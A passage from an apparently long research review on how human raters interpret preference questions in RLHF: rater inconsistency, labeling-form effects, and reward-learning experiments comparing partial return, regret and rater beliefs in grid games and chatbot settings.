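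A value near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. Lower values suggest the rater has a stable view of the theme. Most raters averaged below 1, and their averages formed a continuous range with no separate cluster of bad raters. Age, education, politics and personality hardly predicted these averages.

According to the paper's abstract, filtering out highly inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. The appendix supports smaller effects. The researchers split the raters at the median, repeatedly drew panels of five, and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels from the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 labels, and panels from the less consistent half flipped 11. The 18.6% seems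 to come from adding these together to get 28 out of 150. If so, removing the inconsistent raters would flip only about 11% of the labels.

Similarly, the 13.2 points are the difference in average rating between the two halves. If the halves are equal in size, removing one moves the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Li and colleagues had also deliberately filled the dataset with borderline prompts, whose labels flip easily. Removing a random half of the raters would presumably have flipped some labels too.

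A more basic problem with the measure is that prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose five prompts about guns range from the legal steps for buying one to a plan for smuggling them. A careful rater might score them 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95, and could come out as no more consistent than chance. A rater who scored every gun prompt between 90 and 100 and every privacy prompt between 10 and 20 would look very consistent.

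Raters with higher inconsistency scores tended to give lower harm ratings on average (correlation −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data toward permissive judgments. Another possible explanation is that people who draw finer distinctions within a theme find fewer prompts harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering or reweighting by this measure produces a better reward model.

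### Misreadings that pass every repeat test

A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" passes all four of the paper's tests, so filtering would keep this rater and might remove someone who understood the question but found it hard. This is the paper's most important point for semantic drift, and it doesn't depend on the numbers above.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend looking for such misreadings by comparing similar people from different groups, a method known as differential item functioning analysis. Suppose nurses and programmers both rate a chatbot. An analyst matches nurses with programmers who agree with the designers equally often overall, then compares their choices on each pair of replies. If 80% of the programmers but only 45% of the matched nurses prefer a terse, accurate reply to a grieving user, the two groups may understand "helpful" differently. The gap could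 also come from a difference in values, so someone still has to ask the raters. This method can't detect a misreading that both groups share.

Researchers can use factor analysis to compare which ratings rise and fall together in different groups. If helpfulness scores track accuracy in one group and warmth in another, the two groups probably understand "helpfulness" differently. Interviews are more direct and can reveal a misreading that everyone shares.

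The paper's cheapest package of checks repeats 5% to 8% of the items. In its example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 labeling job, but repeating items can't detect a misreading that stays the same each time. Only the most expensive package, which adds at least 50% to the cost, includes group comparisons and interviews with 10 to 20 raters. But a company could interview ten raters before the labeling starts for very little money, without buying the whole package.

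Designers can also label some comparisons themselves and check whether raters agree. Coyne associates this method with the view that raters extend the designers' judgment. It would work best with pairs where the likely readings of the instructions favor different replies, such as an accurate but cold reply and a warm but vague one. If the designers mean "informative", the accurate reply is correct, and the exercise becomes a small known-answer study. The method makes less sense if the company wants the raters' own opinions.

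Asking raters to explain their choices is less reliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare chatbot replies and give reasons. On four trials per person, the page that asked for reasons presented the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One participant had picked a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

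Wu takes this as evidence that raters construct their preferences. That conclusion may be too strong, because people who trust a web page and can no longer see both replies might fail to notice a swap even if they had a real preference. But the finding suggests that an interviewer should ask raters what they thought the question meant before asking why they chose a reply.

### Same definitions, different forms

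*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study that Kreuter worked on, tested whether the design of a labeling form affects the models trained on the labels. The researchers recruited 917 Americans to label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Every rater read the same definitions and examples and could reread the definitions at any time. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five forms and collected three sets of labels per tweet for each form.

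| Form | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| A: both categories on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D: hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E: offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

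Form A produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Seeing the two categories together might have led some raters to take "offensive language" to mean language that is offensive but not hateful, much as some readers of the Linda problem take "bank teller" to exclude feminists. This would explain why there were fewer offensive language labels, but not why there were also fewer hate speech labels. A simpler explanation is that raters using form A could tick one box and move on, while the other forms made them answer each question separately. Between forms D and E, each category received more labels on the form that listed it first, possibly because raters got tired.

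The researchers then trained language classifiers on the labels from each form and tested them on tweets from all five. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on tweets with and without the label, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. These differences are modest, but the models also disagreed about individual tweets. Agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.68 to 0.90 for offensive language, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

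Kern and colleagues found that a model trained on labels from one form had no advantage in predicting other labels from that form. It should have had one if each form had given raters a different idea of hate speech, so the result counts somewhat against drift as the explanation, although a model trained on 2,250 tweets may be too crude to pick up a subtle change in meaning. The experiment shows that the form affects the labels and the models, but it can't show how raters read the question, because nobody asked them how they understood it.

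A later paper, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), proposes a way to check whether labels change with a rater's condition during a session, which would help test the fatigue explanation.

Kern and colleagues left open whether AI systems that label data are also sensitive to the form. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) has since tested one aspect of this by rewording a language model's labeling instruction without changing its meaning. Replacing words with synonyms made little difference, but restructuring the clauses produced results that differed from those of the other versions by 8 to 28 percentage points. A company that replaces its raters with a model will therefore still have to test the wording of its instructions.

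### Choosing between principles

Even a rater who understands each principle may have to choose between them. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes every preference label as a small act of interpretation, because a principle like "avoid harm" doesn't specify how much weight to give it in a borderline case.

Buyl and colleagues measured how often such choices arise. They asked the language model GPT-4o which of two replies better followed each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", that an earlier project had collected from the public. The pairs of replies came from two safety datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. In 15% to 20% of pairs, at least two principles favored different replies. In the rest, either no principle favored a reply or all that did favored the same one.

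Human raters chose against the principles in 28.9% of the HH-RLHF cases where the principles agreed, and in 14% to 20% of such cases in PKU-SafeRLHF, depending on whether the question was about general preference, helpfulness or safety. The paper calls these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. The raters weren't applying this list of principles, so they can't have misread it. GPT-4o's judgments are also debatable. It contradicted itself less than 1% of the time, but on HH-RLHF, Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted it in 9.3% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%. The 28.9% is therefore not a drift rate, though it may include some drift.

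PKU-SafeRLHF has separate labels for which reply is better, more helpful and safer, so the researchers could compare what raters prioritized under each question. They ranked the principles by how often each one won when it conflicted with others. The ranking for "better" ordered about 26% of the pairs of principles differently from the ranking for "more helpful", and about 32% differently from the ranking for "safer". Raters evidently didn't treat "better" as a synonym for either. But if the designers never decided how to weigh safety against helpfulness, the raters had no intended answer to depart from.

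### When the usual assumptions are good enough

Many comparisons are easy, as defenders of current practice can point out and Ghafouri and colleagues accept. If one reply is more accurate, kinder and more practical than the other, it doesn't matter which of these qualities a rater takes "helpful" to mean. The PluriHarms data also support the point that many comparisons are easy. Li and colleagues included a few clear-cut requests as a check, and the clearly harmful ones received an average rating of 92, while the clearly harmless ones received 7.

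But a comparison can feel easy even when the choice depends on how the rater reads the instructions. A rater who wants information and one who wants warmth may instantly make opposite choices between an accurate, cold reply and a warm, vague one. Close comparisons also have a disproportionate effect on training. Wu trained reward models after reversing 30% of the labels. The smaller of two models changed its preference in 40% of cases when the reversed labels were on the closest pairs, compared with 23% when they were on the clearest. The usual accuracy check may not reveal such damage, since reversing a random 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

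Raters can also disagree because their values really differ. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of toxic behavior online gave higher harm ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. Such traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Knowing a person's previous ratings helped more in predicting new ones. GPT-4.1's predictions were off by about 19 points on average when it had examples from the same person, compared with 25 when it had examples averaged across people.

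Raters' earlier answers predict their later ones, which is good evidence that the ratings aren't mostly random. But this can't show whether raters differ in their values or in how they read the word "harmful", because a private definition would make their answers just as predictable. The distinction hardly matters for PluriHarms, because its instructions told raters to apply their own values, but it would matter to a company that had a particular definition in mind.

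The remaining defense is that averaging removes noise, which is true when raters' mistakes are independent. If each of five raters has a 20% chance of choosing the wrong reply by accident, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time.

Averaging over many raters corrects misreadings less well than random errors, even when most raters understand the question. Suppose 60% of raters read "helpful" as intended, and 95% of them choose the accurate reply over the warm one. The other 40% take it to mean "supportive", and only 5% of them choose the accurate reply. Overall, 59% choose it, so a large enough panel gets the majority label right. But a reward model learns from the proportions. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the accurate reply would score 2.9 points higher than the warm one if every rater had read the question as intended, but the model learns a difference of less than 0.4. If the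 same 40% had clicked at random, the difference would have been 1.2, but the differences between all other pairs would have shrunk too, leaving the order of the scores the same. The misreading shrinks the difference only where accuracy and warmth conflict, so a slightly warmer reply can outscore a much more accurate one.

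## Reward-learning experiments where the true goal is known

When a rater chooses between an accurate reply and a warm one, researchers can't tell from the choice which question the rater answered, because nobody knows how much each reply is really worth. In a game, researchers can set the goal themselves. They teach people how many points each event is worth, ask them to compare short stretches of play, and hide the point values from the learning system. They can then calculate which choice each interpretation of the question would lead to and compare these with the choices people made. They can also have the system play using the reward it has learned and measure its true score.

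In these experiments, researchers teach participants a goal, which determines the correct answers to questions about their preferences. This works only if participants adopt the goal, so researchers test them on the rules and drop those who do badly, sometimes more than half.

### Three ways to score a path

Several of the experiments use a game in which a van makes deliveries on a grid. In a simple version, every move costs 1 point, a coin adds 1, and reaching the goal adds 50 and ends the game. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) uses this version to show how three reasonable ways of scoring a path can disagree.

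*Partial return* is the sum of the rewards collected along the path:

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

The other two scores also depend on what could happen afterwards. Let V(s) be the number of points that a perfect player could expect to collect from position s onward. The *change in expected return* is how much better or worse the path has made the van's prospects, including what it has already collected:

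change in expected return = partial return + V(end) − V(start)

*Regret* adds up what each decision cost. If Q(s, a) is the expected total from making move a at position s and playing perfectly from then on, then

regret = Σ [V(s_t) − Q(s_t, a_t)]

The best available move has a regret of zero, and every other move has a positive regret.

Suppose the van is six moves from the goal, so V(start) is 50 − 6 = 44. Path A goes three moves toward the goal and passes no coins. Path B goes three moves the other way and picks up two coins, each of which the van can collect only once.

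| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −1 |
| Value of the end position | 47 | 41 |
| Change in expected return | 0 | −4 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

B is better by partial return, and A is better by the other two measures. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater who goes by partial return picks B 88% of the time, while one who goes by regret picks A 98% of the time. A system that assumes raters go by partial return would give the second rater's choice of A a probability of only 12%, and would adjust its rewards to make that choice more likely.

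When nothing in a game is random, regret is the change in expected return with the sign reversed. The two can differ when chance is involved. A $2 lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100 is worth $1 on average, so buying one has a regret of $1 whether it wins or not. If it wins, the partial return and the change in expected return are both $98. The question "Who did better, the winner or the person who kept their $2?" therefore has two sensible answers, depending on whether it is about the result or the decision.

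### What people go by when nobody tells them

Most reward learning since Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper has assumed that people compare clips of behavior by partial return, the total reward collected within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues doubted this assumption in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). They describe one car speeding toward a brick wall that it hasn't hit yet, and another that escapes a crash with only a scrape. Partial return favors the first car because only the second has lost points for touching the wall.

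To test the assumption, the researchers recruited people online and taught them a fuller version of the delivery game, with points expressed as dollars. Brick roads and roadblocks cost extra, and hitting a sheep cost $50 and ended the game. After some practice, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. After removing people who misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

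They then used the true rewards to predict these choices, once by partial return and once by regret. They scored the predictions with the log-probability penalty used to train reward models, which is 0.69 for predicting 50% every time. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret 0.57, equivalent to giving people's actual choices a probability of about 54% and 57% respectively. Regret therefore describes people better than partial return does, but neither describes them very well. One reason may be that regret assumes people recognise the best moves, which the researchers had deliberately made hard to find.

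In a second, more direct analysis, among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to pick the path that had improved the van's position more, with a correlation of at least 0.3. They were evidently considering what could happen after the path ended. But nothing in this game was random, so the study can't show whether people judged the driver's decisions or the van's prospects.

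Christiano and colleagues' own results point the same way. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) note in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that the rewards learned in those experiments anticipated later events, which partial return shouldn't do.

This matters less for the learned reward when there is more data. Knox and colleagues divided the human choices into training sets of different sizes and used each learned reward to drive a simulated van. With about 18 to 90 choices, assuming regret led to near-optimal driving more often than the other assumption did. With about 180 or more, both assumptions always led to near-optimal driving.

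Partial return did that well only with a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers had collected solely to improve its performance. Without them, it did worse than driving at random. Comparisons of equally long paths can't show whether an ordinary move is good or bad in itself. If each move earned 1 point instead of costing 1, paths A and B would both gain 6 points and the difference between them would stay at 2. The predicted choices would be the same, but the best plan would change from reaching the goal quickly to driving around forever. A comparison in which one path finishes early can show whether moves earn or lose points.

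Regret avoids this problem because such a change in the rewards would also change which moves are best. The paper proves that a learner that correctly assumes people judge by regret will, with unlimited data, find a reward under which the same behavior is best as under the true one. A learner that assumes partial return has no such guarantee, even when people do judge by partial return.

### When the learner mistakes regret for reward

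If people go by regret, most systems wrongly assume partial return, yet they still work. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. The number such a system learns for each move is the *advantage* rather than the reward. Advantage is regret with the sign reversed, so it is zero for the best move and negative for the rest. An agent that treats these numbers as rewards will still make the best move everywhere, because every other move has a negative value. So a system can be built on the wrong assumption about which question people answered and still learn to behave perfectly. It even learns faster, because each number already includes the move's long-term consequences.

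This holds exactly only if the numbers are exact, and with limited data the best moves will come out slightly above or below zero. If the van can drive in a small circle whose moves add up to +0.1, an agent maximizing its total would circle forever. If every circle adds up to less than zero, the agent will instead try to finish, which is harmful in a game it should keep playing.

The researchers compared this mistaken use of the numbers with the correct one, which is to pick the move with the highest number. The two methods performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and the sign of the best circle predicted which would do better in 73 of those. Including comparisons that continue past the end of the game, where every step is worth zero, moved the numbers closer to the right level but did not fully correct them. The mistake was usually harmless, but when it did cause harm, the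 designer would have had difficulty predicting how.

The learned numbers are also specific to one map. If somebody moves the goal from the east to the west, "driving east is good" becomes false, but "the goal is worth 50" remains true.

### Changing the people instead of the formula

Designers usually respond to a mismatch by looking for a better response model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to get people to answer the question that the formula assumes. They used three methods, all with the delivery game.

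The most direct method was to show people the quantity. While comparing paths, 39 people saw each path's partial return, labelled as its score, and 43 saw its regret, labelled as its opportunity cost. A control group of 42 saw neither. Everyone answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?", and nobody told them to use the numbers. This can't be done in practice, because calculating the numbers requires the reward that the system is trying to learn. But it does show how much people's answers change when they can see the information.

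The researchers also trained people, with ten in each group. One group learned to calculate the "score so far", which is partial return, and another the "biggest possible final score", which is partial return plus the value of the end position. They practised on example pairs with feedback, and the instructions warned them against the rival method. They were then asked for the quantity by name, as in "which path has the highest score so far?" The results therefore reflect both the training and the very explicit question.

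In the third experiment, only the question changed. Nine people per group saw one of these wordings:

- "Which path do you prefer?" (control)
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (aimed at partial return)
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (aimed at regret)

The researchers had drawn up the two targeted questions themselves and chosen between candidates by a vote among the paper's authors.

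Two follow-ups tested whether training carries over to a new game and whether rewording works in a game with chance events. The table gives the share of choices that match those of someone who applied the target quantity without error. The last column shows whether the system learned a better reward from the steered group's choices than from the control group's.

| Method and target | People, steered and control | Match, control | Match, steered | Significant shift? | Learned reward |
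|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display: partial return | 39 and 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes | Better |
| Display: regret | 43 and 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes | Better |
| Training: partial return | 10 and 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes | Worse |
| Training: regret | 10 and 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes | Better |
| Training, new game: partial return | 10 and 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes | Better |
| Training, new game: regret | 10 and 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | No | Better |
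| Question: partial return | 9 and 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes | Better |
| Question: regret | 9 and 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | No | Better |
| Question, chance events: change in expected return | 10 and 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | No | Better |
| Question, chance events: regret | 10 and 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | No | Mixed |

### What rewording the question did

Asking about "immediate outcomes" moved people's choices about ten percentage points toward partial return, while asking about "decision-making" made almost no difference. The control group's choices already matched regret 70% of the time, so in this game people may take "Which path do you prefer?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to mean much the same thing. The group asked about immediate outcomes still gave some weight to where the van ended up, so the new wording only partly changed the question they answered.

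The evidence for the ten-point shift is weaker than its p-value (below 0.05) suggests. The tests treat every choice as independent, but nine people made all 437 choices in that group, and one person's choices probably resemble each other. The formula for interviewer effects also applies to raters. If the correlation between one person's choices were 0.05, the standard error of the difference would rise from 3.3 points to about 6. The ten-point shift would then no longer be significant, though the 22-point shift after training in partial return still would be.

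The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 people they recruited for this experiment for doing badly on the comprehension or attention checks. They settled for nine people per group after failing to find a tenth for one group in time. The exclusions are necessary for the goal to count as known, but the remaining participants understand the game unusually well.

The game with chance events also had tunnels. A van that entered one came out of another at random, which helped on average if the van was far from the goal and hurt if it was close. Regret and change in expected return could differ, because a bad choice could still turn out well. To target change in expected return, the researchers asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The answers didn't move significantly toward that target, but they did move significantly toward regret. The p-value for the move toward regret is below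 0.05 in the main text and below 0.01 in an appendix.

People may have taken "to start with" as a request for the best opening decision. Nobody asked them, and with several comparisons the result could also be chance. If the result is real, it is the clearest case in these experiments of people answering a different question from the one the designer meant to ask. A few cognitive interviews would have been an easy way to find out how people understood the phrase.

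### Why regret training did not carry over

In the new game, which had different costs and rewards, people steered a spaceship toward Earth. Those who had learned to use partial return in the van game continued to use it, but those who had learned to use regret matched regret no better than the control group did.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people. The regret group did find it harder to focus than the partial-return group, but its average rating was 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), which doesn't sound like exhaustion. The regret group also rated its ability to work out the quantity lower, at 4.6 out of 7 compared with 6.0.

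Another explanation in the paper, that people had little room to improve, seems stronger. The control group already matched regret 72.9% of the time, and regret training in the original game had only brought people to 75.4%. The paper suggests teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of arithmetic, since they seem to do something like this already.

### Better answers and worse rewards

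The researchers again learned rewards from portions of the data and counted how often the resulting van drove nearly as well as possible. Steering usually helped, though they judged this by comparing curves, without significance tests. Oddly, the "decision-making" question and the regret training in the new game both led to better rewards, although neither had measurably changed people's answers. Either those answers contained something useful that the measure of matching didn't detect, or some of the improvements are luck.

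Partial-return training made people's choices fit the formula much better, yet the system learned a worse reward from them. Most of the paths in this experiment were random sequences of three moves, so very few pairs included a path that ended early at the goal. The system therefore had little evidence about whether an ordinary move was good or bad. The learned rewards improved considerably when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons that included early-ending paths. Without these comparisons, people's answers lacked information the system needed, even though people were answering almost exactly the question it assumed.

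### Beliefs about what the agent can do

Regret compares each action with optimal behaviour, but a rater may instead be thinking of how the actual agent will behave. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a short road along a cliff edge and a long road well away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and the long road is better for a clumsy one. Two raters who both want the car to arrive quickly and safely could therefore choose differently, because one is asking which route is best for a perfect driver and the other which is best for this car.

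The researchers tested the idea with simulated driving videos. One group first watched the car obey the rules and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group.

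People who had seen the crashes favored caution more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we pick one person at random from each group, the crash viewer's chance of being the more cautious one is 31 percentage points higher than the other person's. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video.

These participants brought their own views about driving, so the true goal wasn't known, which limits what the study can establish. A crash video might lower people's opinion of the car, but it might also change what they want by reminding them how much they dislike crashes. People who had seen the crashes wrote more worried comments about the car's skills, which fits the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second. The analysis kept only the answers people gave with the highest confidence, and the videos could have affected confidence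 too.

The paper's simulations have a known goal. An agent crosses a small grid with a goal and two cliff squares, and makes some share of its moves at random. A simulated labeller compares paths using an assumption about that share, which may be wrong. When the agent made no random moves and the labeller correctly assumed this, the trained agent scored 7.92 on average. When the labeller instead assumed half the moves were random, the score fell to 3.47. When half the moves really were random, the agent scored −7.36 if the labeller assumed so and −8.45 if the labeller assumed none were, because the agent then learned to walk too close to the cliffs.

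Accurate beliefs did not always produce the best result. When 10% of moves were random, the labeller who assumed none were random got a better result (3.11) than the labeller who knew the true rate (1.47).

Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage in a simplified setting, where labellers compare single moves without error. If a labeller misjudges the value of one move by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is how much a point on the next step counts compared with a point now. With γ at 0.9, an error of 1 point can make the agent lose up to 10 points, because it may repeat the bad move many times.

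### Beliefs about how the world works

A rater can also be wrong about the environment. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (IJCAI 2026), Shaheen, West and Zhang asked 211 people, mostly students, to help an elf plan a route to a cookie across a grid full of holes. They told a random half that the ground was stable, so walking beside a hole was safe, and the rest that it was slippery and sloped toward the holes. Everyone had the same goal. Nobody saw the elf carry out a plan, so nobody could find out what the ground was really like.

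Participants gave feedback by choosing between two plans, dragging points on a plan to correct it, and placing obstacles that forced the elf to plan again. The researchers measured how closely the results resembled the best routes for slippery ground and for stable ground.

The instructions made a large difference. People who were told that the ground was stable gave feedback about one standard deviation closer to the direct routes. The researchers estimated how much of this difference came through people's beliefs, using their ratings of how likely the elf was to slip. Beliefs accounted for 0.59 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.92) when the pictures showed grass and 0.33 (0.15 to 0.55) when they showed ice. The pattern didn't differ detectably between the three kinds of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections probably wouldn't remove the problem.

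The rest of the effect, about half to two-thirds of the total, went through something other than the measured belief. Some of it may be obedience. The instructions described the ground without telling anyone which route to choose, but a participant who reads that the edges are "completely safe" can guess what the experimenter expects. Dividing the effect this way also depends on statistical assumptions, because the researchers randomized the instructions, not the beliefs. Real misconceptions are also usually subtler than confusing solid ground with ice.

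If a system knows that the ground is stable and sees people choose long detours, it may conclude that they prefer longer routes. It asked which plan is better on this ground, but they answered as if the ground were icy. As with Christiano's hacked camera, they understood the question but had the facts wrong. Here, though, a system that knows the facts can help by including them in the question, since a sentence about the ground changed people's answers.

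When people's mistakes are unknown, a system can try to learn their beliefs along with their goals. Marklund and Van Roy imagine a grid with a treasure on the right. The person wrongly believes that an agent leaving by the left edge will reappear on the right, so they prefer a path that goes left. A learner that assumes preferences reflect regret, and has a correct model of the grid, will infer that there is something valuable on the left.

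They propose scoring a path by its bootstrapped return:

bootstrapped return = partial return + V̂(end)

This resembles the change in expected return, but V̂ is the person's own estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. The system fits both the rewards and V̂ to the person's choices. It can separate the two because paths that end in the same position have the same V̂, so a choice between them depends only on the rewards along the way. In the treasure example, the system learns a high V̂ at the left edge and still assigns the reward to the treasure.

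The paper proves that this recovers the person's goals if a reward function can express them. The proof also assumes that the person imagines the future consistently and believes that what happens in a clip has no lasting effect on how the future unfolds. The method also works if people judge by partial return, since V̂ can then be zero everywhere. But the supporting tests are computational, and a system that has to learn beliefs as well as rewards will presumably need more answers.

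### Whether steering distorts what people want to say

A company that trains its raters to answer the way its formula assumes could end up with very consistent data about something the raters don't care about. In the training experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked people how often they agreed with the rule they had learned. Those taught regret averaged 6.3 out of 7, but those taught partial return averaged 4.2, so some people in the second group were apparently giving answers they thought were wrong.

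The researchers reply that their methods try to change only how people turn what they want into a choice between two paths, not what they want. They add that no formula will capture everyone's way of choosing, and that even a perfect one might be too hard to compute with, so designers have reason to bring people closer to a formula that works. They also consider whether steering only taught people the rules of the game better. If it had, one group should have been the best match for both targets, but in the three main experiments each steered group fit its own target better than the other groups did.

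This is a good answer for the delivery game, where the researchers assigned the rewards and participants had no wishes of their own to distort. It is less convincing for raters with real opinions, because nobody could check that the steering had not changed those opinions.

The harm done by asking only about immediate outcomes depends largely on what the system can work out for itself. Suppose a path ends with the van one square from a sheep and heading straight for it. A rater asked which path has "better immediate outcomes" can't count the coming collision against that path. This does no harm if the system has an accurate map and has learned the penalty for hitting a sheep, because it can predict the collision itself. Otherwise, it misses information it needed from the rater.

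The paper suggests that future work could collect separate answers to differently worded questions, so that raters can judge both partial return and regret. The system could then learn from the partial return answers that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and from the regret answers not to buy the ticket.

Steering people's beliefs raises a similar concern. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters what the agent can currently do. They consider this informing rather than manipulating only if the examples are representative, so a company that hides the agent's crashes is manipulating its raters. A comparable test for a reworded question would be to tell raters what the system will conclude from their answers and see whether they still stand by those answers.

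### From grids to language models

All of these experiments used grids or driving videos. Chatbot raters usually compare two complete replies to one prompt, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between the three quantities largely vanish when the system treats each reply as a self-contained decision. If nothing happens after the reply, there are no future prospects to consider, so the better reply is better on all three.

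The differences reappear when the conversation continues. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a table for tonight but doesn't mention a city. One reply guesses the city and makes a booking, and the other asks which city the user is in. The second reply has achieved nothing so far, but asking is clearly the better decision. "Which response is better?" could refer to the results so far or to the decision, so a rater who prefers the booking may have understood the instructions correctly.

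Knox and colleagues argue that regret better explains how companies have trained chatbots. Systems such as ChatGPT hold conversations of many turns, but they are trained to choose each reply for its own score, ignoring the scores of later replies. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because an agent should take future rewards into account too. If the score is an advantage, it already includes the reply's consequences for the rest of the conversation. The training code is the same either way, so the interpretation makes no difference for a chatbot trained like this, but it would matter for a system that added up scores over a whole conversation. If those scores were advantages with small errors, the system could acquire an arbitrary tendency to cut conversations short or to prolong them, like the van that drives in circles.

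The percentages from the grid experiments shouldn't apply to chatbots. Participants knew the exact value of a coin and could count moves, but a chatbot's reply has no "score so far" for a rater to calculate. Changing the question is the only one of the three methods a company could copy directly, but it had the smallest and least certain effects.

The findings that people look beyond what they are shown and that their beliefs affect what they expect to see seem more likely to hold for language models. For example, a rater might compare two partly finished attempts at a programming task, one a small patch and the other the beginning of an ambitious rewrite. The rater's choice may depend mostly on whether they think the model can finish the rewrite, which is neither part of the question nor recorded in the label.

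Researchers could test this with text by giving raters an invented scoring scheme for customer-service conversations and stopping each conversation halfway. They would randomize both the question they ask and what they tell raters about the assistant's abilities. They would then know the true goal, as in the delivery game. Researchers don't know the true goal in the rating data that companies collect now, where raters apply their own idea of "helpful".

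## Systems that write their own questions, and the simulated users they are tested on

In the delivery game, researchers wrote one question and used it for every comparison. Some newer assistants calculate what information they need, as a formula or a list of numbers, and a language model turns each calculation into a new English question. Researchers can't test these questions on people first, because the model writes each one just before the user sees it. The question may differ in meaning from the calculation, and the user may then interpret it in yet another way.

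### From ten numbers to two headlines

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, describe OPEN, a program that learns which news articles a person would like to read. It works in six steps:

1. The language model GPT-4 lists ten topics that could affect the choice, such as "Science and Environment" or "Food and Cooking", and ranks them by likely importance.
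2. The program generates a large number of imaginary readers, which the paper calls personas. Each persona is a list of ten weights, positive for topics the reader likes and negative for topics the reader dislikes. The weights vary most on the topics that GPT-4 ranked highest.
3. Each possible question compares two articles with two topics each, which gives 990 combinations. The program picks the one with the highest expected information gain.
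4. GPT-4 turns the two lists of topics into an English question, and invents a headline and a one-sentence description for each article.
5. The user picks an article. The program favors the personas most likely to have made the same choice, and generates a new set that resembles them.
6. When the program has to predict a choice between two real articles, GPT-4 marks which of the ten topics each one contains, and the program adds up the weights.

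Suppose the best question is a choice between an article on science and food and one on politics and sports. One persona has weights of 1 for science, 0.5 for food, −0.5 for politics and 0 for sports, so the two articles score 1.5 and −0.5. The Bradley–Terry formula gives this persona a 0.88 probability of picking the first article. A second persona has weights of 0.5 for politics, 0.5 for sports and 0 for everything else, so its probability of picking the first article is 0.27. If the user picks the first article, the odds that the user matches the first persona rather than the second rise by a factor of 3.3.

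This calculation uses the lists of topics and ignores the headlines. Suppose GPT-4 writes "Scientists test whether kimchi improves gut health" for the first article, and a user with stomach trouble picks it. The program raises its weights for science and food but not for health, which was on neither list, even though health was the reason for the choice. The user read the headline correctly, but GPT-4 had changed the question by writing a headline about health.

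The screen shows the general question beside the invented articles, so users can also answer about either one. Someone who loves food writing but hates kimchi would have to decide whether the question is about the topics or the kimchi article.

Handa and colleagues tested OPEN and several alternatives on groups of 39 to 48 people recruited online. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of real *New York Times* articles. The researchers measured how much the answers improved predictions of those choices, giving more credit to early improvements. OPEN's questions led to better predictions than comparisons that GPT-4 made up without the calculation.

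Another group saw the lists of numbers themselves, with a key to the topics, and predictions for them were significantly worse. One participant wrote, "I was thoroughly confused, however I think I figured it out". The numbers were as faithful to the intended query as any wording could be, so even a faithful wording can leave people unsure what to answer.

The study didn't check whether GPT-4's English matched the lists. The better predictions are evidence against the worst kinds of drift, since answers to unrelated questions wouldn't have helped. But the predictions could still have been better even if many headlines were like the kimchi one, because such headlines would only slow the learning and credit some choices to the wrong topics.

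### Scoring the question before or after writing it

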